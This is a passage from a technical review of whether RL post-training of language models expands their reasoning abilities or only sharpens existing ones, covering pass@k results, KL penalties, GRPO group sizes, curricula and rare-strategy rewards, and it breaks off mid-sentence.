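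The 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass through the problems, and its largest gain in accuracy came at the same time. Pass@64 dipped towards the end of training. A stronger KL penalty kept pass@64 stable and preserved some prose solutions, with about the same pass@1. But in Yue and colleagues' runs, which used a weaker penalty, pass@128 was much lower with the penalty than without it.

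The format that dominated after RL was not always the most common one beforehand. One model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and RL moved it to TinyGSM, the more accurate format. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares were similar, but RL moved the model to OpenMathInstruct1 and accuracy fell. The 1-billion-parameter model moved to prose, which had been its rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM. An idealised model with a separate logit for each response would not predict this move, because TinyGSM was both more probable and better rewarded than prose.

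In every case, RL amplified something from pretraining. But the initial frequencies were a poor guide to which format would win.

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues also tried a form of self-SFT in which they sampled 64 responses per problem, removed duplicates, and restarted from the base model for each round of fine-tuning. The model shifted mildly towards a single format, and the results were consistently worse than PPO's. Conditioning on correctness should produce roughly this mild shift, because it preserves the proportions among correct responses.

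### Smaller tests from 2026

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of RL on 30 mathematics problems. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The trained model solved none of the problems that the initial model had failed in 64 attempts, so Verma cancelled a planned longer run.

Pass@64 fell by only one problem, from 20 to 19. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will miss it in all 64 about 27% of the time, so another set of samples could easily have reversed the order. Verma acknowledges that 30 problems don't give a precise estimate, and that he didn't test prolonged RL, for which other researchers make stronger claims.

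In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When they drew 64 samples for each problem from the initial model, it solved all 29 at least once.

Problems counted as "wrong before RL" if the initial model failed them in a single attempt that always took the most likely token. When sampled, the same model solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average, and it solved 91% of them at least once in 16 attempts. A problem can therefore look newly solved after RL when the initial model could already solve it. The result can't show whether RL helps with problems that the initial model almost never solves, because the set contained none.

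Du and colleagues found that in short runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, much of the improvement was in formatting, since the reward required the answer to appear in a particular wrapper. Accuracy when the wrapper was required rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Progress then seemed to stop, which they attributed to the scheduled decay of the learning rate. After 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, accuracy regardless of format reached 40.8%, against 30.0% for the initial model. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. It doesn't necessarily show that the model can solve new problems, because single-attempt accuracy also rises when a model more often gives correct answers it could already produce.

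Researchers can also read the same rise in coverage in opposite ways. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model through RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check of the answer determines the reward. Between the first and last checkpoints, pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of about three problems out of the 128 used to measure pass@256. They take the high coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) defines expansion as a rise in pass@k at large k, so the same result would count as expansion under its definition.

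Their better evidence comes from the model's internal activations. They planted arithmetic errors in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from these activations. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 checkpoints, which suggests that RL hadn't changed how the model represents such errors. But pass@1 rose by only 3.3 points, so there was little improvement to explain.

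### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if the final answer is right, even when the reasoning is wrong. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Guessing probably helps the initial model more than the RL-trained model, because the initial model's mistakes produce a wider range of answers.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read all the correct-answer responses to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems whose answers the model could sometimes guess without writing out reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had a sound solution for five of six, and a seventh was too unclear to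 judge. The trained model had a sound solution for four of six.

These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern, but the numbers are small and "sound" is a matter of judgement. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct uses a valid method but makes two arithmetic errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The final answer is right only because the two errors happen to cancel.

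Programming is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing on programming tasks. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports the opposite on LiveCodeBench, where RL-trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stayed about 10 points ahead of their distilled initial models from k = 8 to k = 64. Guessing can't explain this disagreement, but the models had different starting points and training, and the lead at k = 64 could still disappear at a larger k.

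### How many attempts count?

Whether the initial model counts as able to solve a problem depends on how many samples it is allowed, such as 64. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) gives the initial and trained models the same number of attempts and labels a problem "support expansion" if only the trained model solves it. This makes the comparison fair, but the labels can still change with the number of attempts.

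The number of samples drawn during training would be a less arbitrary choice, since the argument is that RL can't reward what it never samples. In Yue and colleagues' 450-step run, the batch sizes imply about 230 samples per training problem. A solution with a probability of 0.1% has a 21% chance of appearing among them, a third of its chance in 1,024 samples. The initial model can therefore pass a problem at pass@1,024 with a solution that RL would probably never have sampled on that problem. If RL nevertheless makes such a solution common, the improvement must have come largely from training on other problems.

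That kind of transfer is the main gap in the argument from sampling, which treats each response separately even though a model's responses share parameters. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models only on GSM8K, yet some gained about 10 points on the harder MATH-500. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, the models' pass@1 hardly changed while pass@64 improved. This is the reverse of sharpening, although lucky guesses may explain part of the improvement.

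The objection to this view is strongest for very rare behaviours. If the initial model produces a behaviour with a probability of one in a million, a person who asked once a day would wait about 2,700 years on average to see it. If RL raised that probability to one half, the behaviour would accurately be described as "more frequent", but it would be new to anyone using the model.

Yue and colleagues accept that even a model picking tokens at random would eventually produce any solution if k, the number of samples, were large enough. They reply that their base models succeed at k = 128 or 1,024, which are practical numbers of samples. This is a good reply for the problems they tested, because a solution with a one-in-a-million chance per sample would almost never appear in 1,024 samples. For the same reason, they can doubt that RL would find such a solution by itself.

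Their evidence supports a narrower claim than that RL only makes existing behaviours more frequent. It shows that the RL-trained models in these runs rarely solved a problem that the initial model had failed in hundreds of attempts. They limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that RL might go further with longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a case involving repeated interaction. On one class of tool-using tasks, the base model was slightly ahead at k = 1, but the RL-trained model overtook it near k = 4 and led by 4 points at k = 64.

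## The view that RL can establish new behaviours

Researchers who think RL can establish new behaviours accept that it rewards only what the model samples. They argue that this limits a single update much more than a long training run, because every update changes what the model samples next.

### From almost never to usual

A behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability becomes more likely than not after that probability doubles 19 times, even though each doubling only makes an existing behaviour more frequent.

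*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a long training run in which GRPO's clipping let a token's probability rise by a factor of about 1.4 per batch, enough to double in about two batches. At that rate, a token would go from a probability of one in a million to one half in about 39 batches, provided it appeared in every batch and had a positive advantage each time.

That proviso is hard to meet because, with 16 samples per group, a one-in-a-million response turns up about once in 62,500 groups. So the argument works only if something makes the response likely before RL has ever rewarded it.

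One way RL can establish a new behaviour is by first strengthening the skills it requires. Suppose a solution needs three independent steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. The whole solution then has a probability of one in a million. If RL on easier problems, each needing only one of the steps, raises the success rate on every step to 50%, the probability of the whole solution rises to 12.5%, and 88% of groups of 16 samples will contain at least one correct solution. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues more generally that a task can be learnable even if the model never samples a complete solution, because the model may already have the necessary skills separately.

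The calculation assumes that a model with all three skills will combine them, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) fine-tuned some models on two separate skills, recalling facts and reading them from a supplied text, and others directly on questions that needed both. It matched the amount of data and the number of reasoning steps between the two groups. After RL on about 90,000 combined questions, the models that had learned the skills separately did better at every amount of SFT data.

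That RL phase used combined questions, and RL on the separate skills alone does less. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), RL on single operations on data structures often improved those operations but didn't reliably help with tasks that combined several. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), researchers removed a third of the skills from the RL data. Restoring them as isolated exercises did little for longer combinations, but restoring examples that combined them recovered much of the lost performance. So easier problems probably aren't enough unless training also includes problems that combine the skills.

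*TimeThink* (2026), on questions about time series, offers more direct evidence that RL teaches models to combine skills. RL raised scores on the component skills by 0.10 and scores on one type of combined question by 0.18. The paper argues that better component skills alone could not produce the larger gain, but they could if a question needs two skills. If accuracy on each rises from 80% to 90%, accuracy on both together rises from 64% to 81%, a gain of 0.17.

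*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) similarly states that, on current evidence, models may learn through RL to combine skills from pretraining, but it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

### Training for much longer

The best-known claim that RL adds new behaviours comes from *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning; Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). *ProRL* reports many tasks that the initial model never solved, however often it was sampled, but that the trained model solved every time. These were mostly unfamiliar reasoning tasks rather than standard mathematics.

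The initial model had 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had already fine-tuned it on responses from R1. *Scaling Up RL*, the same group's technical report, lists the training data as 40,000 mathematics problems, 24,000 programming problems, 25,000 science questions, 37,000 logic puzzles of 96 kinds and 10,000 instruction-following prompts. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs. A later version of the model trained for 3,000 steps, compared with 450 in the longest run by Yue and colleagues.

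The runs included a small KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, which was at first the starting model. As training went on, this penalty increasingly dominated the updates. Whenever validation scores fell or stalled, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimiser's stored averages of past gradients. After each reset, the penalty kept the model close to that copy instead of pulling it back towards the starting model.

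Between runs, they also added the instruction-following data (in the third run), penalised responses that never ended, doubled the samples per prompt (for two runs) and lengthened the response limit (in the last run). The result therefore shows what a long and closely supervised training process can do, but doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

Average scores rose by about 15 points on mathematics, 14 on programming, 25 on science questions and 55 on logic puzzles. The gain on logic puzzles is hard to interpret because the prompts asked for answers between a particular pair of tags, and the initial model consistently put them in a LaTeX box instead, even on simple arithmetic. A checker that requires the tags would reject all of those answers, including correct ones. The initial model may therefore have been able to solve some of the tasks for which no samples were marked correct.

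The trained model often made little progress on harder types of puzzle. The researchers attribute this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggest that the model may need more fine-tuning data before RL can help. If they are right, prolonged RL worked only where the model already had the reasoning skills and knowledge it needed.

More steps eventually stopped helping. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, found that the later version's mathematics scores levelled off at 3,000 steps and then declined. Raising the number of samples per prompt from 16 to 512 started them rising again. Their explanation is that a correct response can lose probability when it is missing from a batch that rewards other responses, as D did in the four-response example. In their one-step analysis, the expected size of this effect depends on

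$$\sum_i p_i^2\,(1-p_i)^N$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$ and $N$ the number of samples. The sum shrinks as $N$ grows. In a simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, of which 10,000 were correct, every correct token gained probability once $N$ was large enough.

Larger groups help most with moderately rare responses. A response with a probability of 0.1% is missing from 98% of groups of 16 and from 60% of groups of 512. A one-in-a-million response is missing from more than 99.9% of groups at either size. Larger groups also don't always improve results. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, runs with 5 and 64 samples per prompt ended at about the same pass@1 and pass@8.

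Several members of the ProRL group also worked on *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which is less optimistic. It concludes that current RL with verifiable rewards can make a model's existing successes more reliable but cause it to lose access to other correct solutions.

### A trillion parameters

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, but Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied RL directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active per token. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening, and suggest that each side of the dispute has described one phase.

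The set-up resembles ProRL's in some ways. The researchers replaced the reference model every 400 steps, and after 2,800 steps they switched to harder problems. They also doubled the response limit every 800 steps, from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Their loss keeps a token whose probability has risen sharply but limits its weight, whereas GRPO's clipping drops such a token from the update. They chose this loss because the base model rarely wrote out its reasoning, so the tokens that begin a derivation were very unlikely. Step-by-step reasoning went from rare to usual in this run without any demonstrations.

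This may also explain part of the early rise in pass@1024. A model that learns to write out its work and finish with a properly marked answer will solve more problems in 1,024 attempts, even if it has learned no new mathematics. The later plateau is hard to interpret too, because coverage stops rising when a test has few unsolved problems left.

Tang and colleagues describe the early gains as unlocking dormant abilities, and they call the base model's knowledge a "rigid upper bound" on what RL can achieve. They don't expect RL to invent a proof technique that never appeared in the pretraining data. Their finding supports the view that RL can raise coverage at a practical number of samples, which Yue and colleagues did not observe, but it doesn't show where the ability to solve the additional problems came from.

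### Whether SFT comes first

The order of training may explain why some researchers see coverage rise and others don't. For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, researchers at Harvard pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on problems modelled on GSM8K, using RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL on the same questions.

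RL alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Even at the checkpoint after 4 billion tokens, pass@1 rose from about 2% to about 18%. When SFT came first, it produced a large gain in pass@32, and RL then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. The researchers conclude that RL sharpens only when it follows SFT. They hypothesize that a model refines solutions it has already seen to the same questions, but must explore if it has seen none.

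From the 10-billion-token checkpoint onwards, both routes ended at similar values of pass@32. The RL stage counts as expansion on one route and sharpening on the other largely because SFT had already increased coverage. A fall in pass@k during RL is therefore weak evidence about whether RL could have found those solutions by itself. Researchers who start from a model with extensive SFT measure only what RL adds to it.

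The order can't explain the whole disagreement. Yue and colleagues started their own run from a base model, with no SFT, and coverage still fell. Liu, Diao and colleagues started ProRL from a model that had already been through SFT, yet they report new solutions. The content of the earlier training probably matters more than its position. R1's responses are unlikely to have covered most of ProRL's puzzles, which would leave room for new solutions, whereas Qwen's pretraining data may well have included many solutions to competition problems.

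The studies also differ in the number of attempts they allowed. The Harvard researchers stopped at 32, but in Yue and colleagues' experiments the initial models often overtook the trained ones only with more attempts than that.

The Harvard result also has limits within its own setting:

- Some runs from checkpoints before 10 billion tokens failed, depending on the random seed. One such run had almost the same training reward as a successful one, but its pass@32 fell. The main results use the successful runs.
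- On the harder MATH problems, RL alone did worse than SFT followed by RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining narrowed the gap, but using a model four times larger did not.
- SFT on all of the roughly 23 solutions available per question gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than RL. RL's advantage was over SFT on a single solution.

SFT and RL can be done together instead of one after the other. Averaging an SFT update and an RL update at every step gave the highest pass@32 of any tested method that used one solution per question, although pass@1 was lower than with RL alone.

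### Problems with no correct samples

GRPO gets no gradient from problems on which every sample fails, and these are the problems where a new behaviour would matter most. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher model to overcome this limitation.

Each of the three rounds starts with 256 samples per training problem, repeated with three random seeds, to find problems that the model rarely or never solves. The teacher writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and SFT trains the model on those solutions. GRPO then trains it on a range of problems, including hard ones and enough solvable ones to produce useful groups.

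The SFT stage only has to make the model succeed at a problem often enough for RL to sample a correct response. If SFT raises the success rate from 0.01% to 1%, the chance that a group of 16 responses contains a correct one rises from 0.16% to about 15%.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the initial models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The table gives the number of individual problems, out of 560 per model. The last column is calculated from the other figures that Cai and colleagues report.

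| Initial model | Unsolved in 256 samples before training | Of these, solved afterwards | Solved before but not afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86 | 53 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 170 | 90 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 161 | 39 | 6 |
| Total | 538 | 226 | 38 |

Some of the 226 are due to chance, since a second set of samples from the untrained models would have solved some of the 538. But chance would also turn some solved problems into unsolved ones, and far fewer problems changed in that direction.

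The initial scores raise a bigger doubt. Qwen2.5-7B has a pass@1 of 17.7% on MATH-500 here, about half the 34.5% that Yue and colleagues measured for the same base model. The DeepSeek model scores only 15.2%, even though DeepSeek trained it specifically to reason. Truncated responses or a strict answer checker could produce such low scores, in which case some of the improvement would be in formatting or length. Ordinary RL also raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the curriculum's 33.3%. The pass@1 values reported after training are also unreliable. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, one table gives 63.9%, while another gives 46.1% and lists 63.9% as pass@2.

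Cai and colleagues compare the initial model, ordinary RL and the full curriculum. Their comparison has no model trained with only the SFT stages, so it is unclear how much of the new coverage came from the teacher.

### Absent, or too rare to measure

None of these experiments shows that a behaviour was absent beforehand. Cai and colleagues calculate that if a model fails 256 independent attempts, its success rate is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. The rate could still be 1% or one in a billion. Showing that it is below one in a million, at the same confidence level, would take about 3 million failed attempts.

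Sampling settings can also make a behaviour look absent. *Scaling Up RL* trained at a temperature of 1.2 but evaluated at 0.6 with top-p sampling at 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens once the others account for 95% of the probability. Suppose a solution depends on a token with a probability of 1%, and the only alternative has 99%. At a temperature of 1.2, the model picks the first token about 2% of the time. Under the evaluation settings, it never picks that token, however many samples are drawn. If ProRL's counts of zero come from similar settings, some could be for solutions that the model sampled fairly often during RL.

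RL is more likely to encounter a rare behaviour during training if the behaviour applies to many problems. A particular solution can appear only on its own problem, so if its probability is one in a million, a few hundred samples will almost certainly miss it. A general habit, such as checking an answer by a second method, can appear on any problem. A 3,000-step run with 256 prompts per step and 16 samples per prompt draws about 12 million responses, so a one-in-a-million habit would appear about 12 times. GRPO could reinforce it each time, although other updates might make it rarer again in between.

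The case for new behaviours is therefore stronger for general habits and combinations of existing skills than for isolated facts or techniques. Failures like ProRL's on the harder puzzles are also to be expected, because the model seems to have lacked some of the skills it needed to combine.

### Whose exploration is it?

If a developer chooses only the problems and their order, the model still writes every response that RL rewards. ProRL's task mix and Ring-Zero's switch to harder problems are choices of this kind, so it is fair to credit what the models learned to their own exploration. The developer's choices can still determine whether that exploration succeeds, because the model may sample a useful step only on an easy problem.

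In Cai and colleagues' curriculum, SFT on teacher-written solutions raises the probability of text that the model might never have written itself. RL then makes the resulting behaviour more reliable, but the behaviour came from the teacher. The test problems were not among those the teacher solved, so the model must have generalised to some extent. But it may have picked up general habits from the teacher's solutions, since the teacher was told to include a check halfway through and consider an alternative method. The experiment is good evidence that a few demonstrations can give RL a behaviour to reinforce, but weak evidence that RL would produce that behaviour without them.

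Training with hints is partly on-policy. Some curricula start the model partway through a correct solution and ask it to finish. If the supplied part contains a step that the model would take once in 10,000 attempts, the hint makes success 10,000 times as likely, and the model explores only the rest. The completion is on-policy for the prompt with the hint, but the whole solution is not on-policy for the original prompt. The developer can remove the hints later in training, and the model may then solve the problem unaided. That would be a new behaviour for practical purposes, but the model would not have discovered the hardest step.

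## What decides whether a rare strategy is strengthened or lost

The same RL run can raise coverage on one test and lower it on another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training took 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 responses per problem. They then drew 1,024 responses to each test question from the initial and trained models. The table shows the percentage scores before and after RL.

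| Test | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@1024 | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
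| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

On most of the mathematics tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But on BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task that the initial models rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1024 rose by 17 points, and Gemma's nearly doubled even though its pass@1 fell.

The AIME changes are too small to mean much. Each test has 30 questions, and Qwen's coverage changed by two questions on each. Before training, Qwen had answered one of the two questions it lost on AIME 2024 correctly in three of 1,024 responses and the other in one of 1,024, while random guessing would produce about one correct response per question. One gain on AIME 2025 looks real, because correct responses rose from zero to 24.

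Most of the new successes on BoxNet are still rare. The trained Qwen model solved 40% of the problems within 256 attempts and 51% within 1,024, so about a tenth of the problems needed more than 256 attempts.

A small net change can also hide larger gains and losses. Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen with 5,000 programming problems added to the data. Its pass@1 on CodeContests rose to 31.6%, but within 1,024 attempts it no longer solved 22 of the 377 problems, while it solved 12 new ones. One of the 22 asks for a sum of differences over as many as 100,000 numbers, which a program can compute quickly if it sorts them first. The initial model solved this problem in 375 of its 1,024 attempts (37%), but after training, every program the model wrote was too slow. The successful strategy wasn't rare before training, so rarity alone can't explain which strategies RL removes.

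### Fewer strategies, some of them unseen before

To find out whether the model's methods had changed, Cheng and colleagues compared 16 responses from Qwen before the mathematics-only run with 16 from after it, on each of 240 questions from six tests. GPT-5.6-Luna, a language model, described the main strategy in each response and then grouped the descriptions without being told which version of Qwen each came from. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the initial model's 16 responses to the same question.

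On one programming question, all 16 of the initial model's programs compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 programs used binary search. Zero uses in 16 programs imply, with 95% confidence, that the initial model used binary search less than about 17% of the time. Binary search therefore became several times more frequent, but the initial model may well have used it occasionally.

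It's unclear how much of the 12.7% comes from training, because Cheng and colleagues didn't draw a second set of responses from the initial model for comparison. That set would also contain some "new" strategies, since a strategy that the initial model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. Some of the fall from 3.24 to 2.66 may be a loss of strategies that lead to wrong answers, because the count includes those too. The six tests don't include BoxNet, where coverage rose most.

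### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain the results with a simplified model that works in two stages. It picks a strategy $z$ from a fixed list, then writes an answer $y$ using that strategy:

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose that on one training problem the model tries algebra 18% of the time, geometry 2% of the time and guessing from a pattern 80% of the time. Algebra and geometry always give the right answer, and guessing never does. The table shows how each kind of training changes the model's choice of strategy.

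| Strategy | Initial model | RL with a very small KL penalty, at convergence | RL with no KL penalty, at 99% success | SFT on a geometry solution, at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 18% | 90% | 98.4% | 0% |
| Geometry | 2% | 10% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Guessing | 80% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

With a very small KL penalty, RL strengthens both working strategies in proportion to their initial probabilities, as conditioning on correctness does. SFT strengthens only the demonstrated strategy, so the model stops using algebra, even though algebra also works.

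Without the penalty, algebra keeps pulling ahead, as the likeliest correct response did in the four-response example, and with further training geometry approaches zero.

A very small penalty may not protect geometry in practice either, because the model settles at 90% and 10% only if training continues indefinitely. Early in training the reward dominates, so the model follows nearly the same path as it would without a penalty. The penalty restores the original ratio only much later, and a run of 200 steps could easily stop before then.

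### How a strategy carries over to other problems

Whether RL strengthens a strategy on a new problem depends on how well the strategy worked on similar training problems. In the theory, a training problem's *overlap* with the new problem measures how similarly the network represents the two. When RL changes the relative odds of two strategies on a training problem, it also changes them on the new problem, by an amount that depends on the overlap. As the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, the model keeps only the strategies that work on the most training problems, with each problem weighted by its overlap.

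Suppose ten training problems each have an overlap of 0.1 with a new problem, and algebra works on all ten while geometry works on six. If the model starts with the same probabilities on the new problem (18% algebra, 2% geometry and 80% everything else) and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, RL cuts geometry from 2% to 0.2%. If only geometry works on the new problem, the model is then only a tenth as likely to solve it as before. But if geometry works on all ten training problems and algebra on six, geometry rises from 2% to 86%.

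A rare strategy can overtake a common one if it works on more of the relevant training problems. Cheng and colleagues use this to explain why RL can either raise or lower coverage. Pass@N at large N depends mostly on problems with a success rate near 1/N. Coverage falls when RL suppresses the strategies these problems need, and rises when RL makes those strategies more common.

The theory shows that coverage can rise without any new strategy. It can't show whether RL ever creates one, because it fixes the list of strategies from the start. It also assumes that training doesn't change how the network represents problems. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure the overlaps, so the theory can explain the lost sorting method only after the fact.

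### What SFT kept and lost

In SFT, a strategy gets credit only for the training problems whose demonstrations use it. A strategy that works on every problem but appears in no demonstration gets no credit, and the theory predicts that the model will stop using it on problems similar to those in training.

Cheng and colleagues compared this with SFT on 40,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. In their main evaluation, SFT raised Qwen's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 14.3% to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% after RL on mathematics. But SFT also lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 66.2% to 22.0%, compared with 59.6% after RL. Qwen's scores fell after SFT on ten of 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma's fell on all 14. The researchers suggest that Qwen lost less because its teacher came from the same model family and probably used similar strategies.

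RL also lowered Gemma's scores on ten of the 14 tests, though mostly by much less than SFT did. Lost strategies may not be the main reason for SFT's low scores. Both SFT models scored 0% on HaluEval, where a model must say whether an answer contains false information and only "Yes" or "No" is accepted. A model that could no longer judge but still answered "Yes" or "No" would be right about half the time, so these models had probably stopped answering in the required format. Another possible reason is that the learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL.

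### Too few correct samples

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, puts more weight on how often the model solves a prompt before training. Zhou studies *pass@k inversion*, in which RL raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large k below the initial model's. Zhou divides the responses to a prompt into correct and wrong ones and assumes that training eventually settles on one kind. It settles on the correct ones if their initial share is above some threshold. Below that, it settles on the wrong ones, and more attempts no longer help.

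RL can eliminate a rare correct response without rewarding wrong answers. A prompt with very few correct responses rarely produces an update, while updates from other prompts make the model's choices less varied, so the correct response can disappear before RL has rewarded it often enough. This explanation fits poorly with the lost sorting problem, where more than a third of the initial responses were correct.

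Zhou predicts that the losses will fall on *boundary prompts*, which the initial model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving within 256 attempts. After GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, an average of 654 boundary prompts went from solved to unsolved. Zhou proposes drawing eight responses to each training prompt from the initial model and, if none is correct, replacing the GRPO update on that prompt with a penalty for moving away from the initial model. This change reduced the number of lost boundary prompts to 91. Pass@256 on Omni-MATH was 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the initial model.

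Two problems cast doubt on these numbers. The scores for the initial model and the first GRPO run match eight figures from Yue and colleagues to the decimal, although those figures are for a 150-step checkpoint and Zhou describes runs of 1,000 steps. The paper also reports an average of 201 lost prompts of all types, which is impossible if that count covers the same prompts as the 654. The account may still be right, but it needs an independent test.

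A group can also contain correct responses and still miss a rare strategy. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the chance that this happens in a group that produces an update:

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

Here $N$ is the group size, $\mu$ the model's success rate and $\tau$ the probability of the rare correct strategy. In the three-strategy example, $\mu$ is 0.20 and geometry's $\tau$ is 0.02. The chance of an update without geometry is 29% for groups of two, 68% for groups of eight, 70% for groups of 16 and 8% for groups of 128. This chance is highest at the group sizes developers normally have the compute to run, because tiny groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include geometry.

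Plyusov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation like BroRL's. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but with medium-sized groups it became concentrated on far fewer of those actions.

### Paying more for rare correct responses

If RL fails to reinforce rare correct responses, a developer can increase the reward for those responses. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, tried this on proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts only valid proofs, so lucky guesses aren't rewarded. They first found that, among correct proofs from training, ordinary GRPO had often raised the probability of those that were already likely, but almost never that of the least likely ones.

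The *unlikeliness reward* ranks the 32 proofs in a group by probability. A correct proof loses about a quarter of its reward if it is the most likely in the group and none if it is the least likely. Wrong proofs still receive no reward. With this reward, a stronger KL penalty and two passes of updates over each batch, the model solved 8,065 theorems during one run through 9,600, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 for the initial model without training. Pass@N improved at large N, but pass@1 fell slightly.

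Most of that improvement didn't require the new reward, since the second pass and the stronger penalty reached 8,008 without it. He et al. think the first pass pushes likely proofs up to GRPO's clipping limit, so the second pass mostly affects unlikely ones. The stronger penalty alone kept coverage from falling but hardly raised it.

Low probability is also an imperfect sign of a rare strategy, because a response can be unlikely just for being long or oddly worded. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a larger language model to group responses by strategy, then divides each response's advantage by its group's size raised to a power between 0 and 1. If the power is 1, five algebra responses together receive the same weight as one geometry response.

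They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and averaged pass@k over all values of k up to 256. On AIME the average was 0.335, compared with 0.273 for ordinary RL and 0.302 for the initial model. On mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, the new method only equalled the initial model's 0.291. The results depend on how well the larger model identifies strategies. The formula also penalises a wrong response more heavily when its strategy is rare, which could make the model less likely to try unusual methods.

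Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, propose a reward that subtracts $\gamma \log \pi_0(y)$ for correct responses only, where $\pi_0$ is the initial model. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy makes each correct response's probability proportional to

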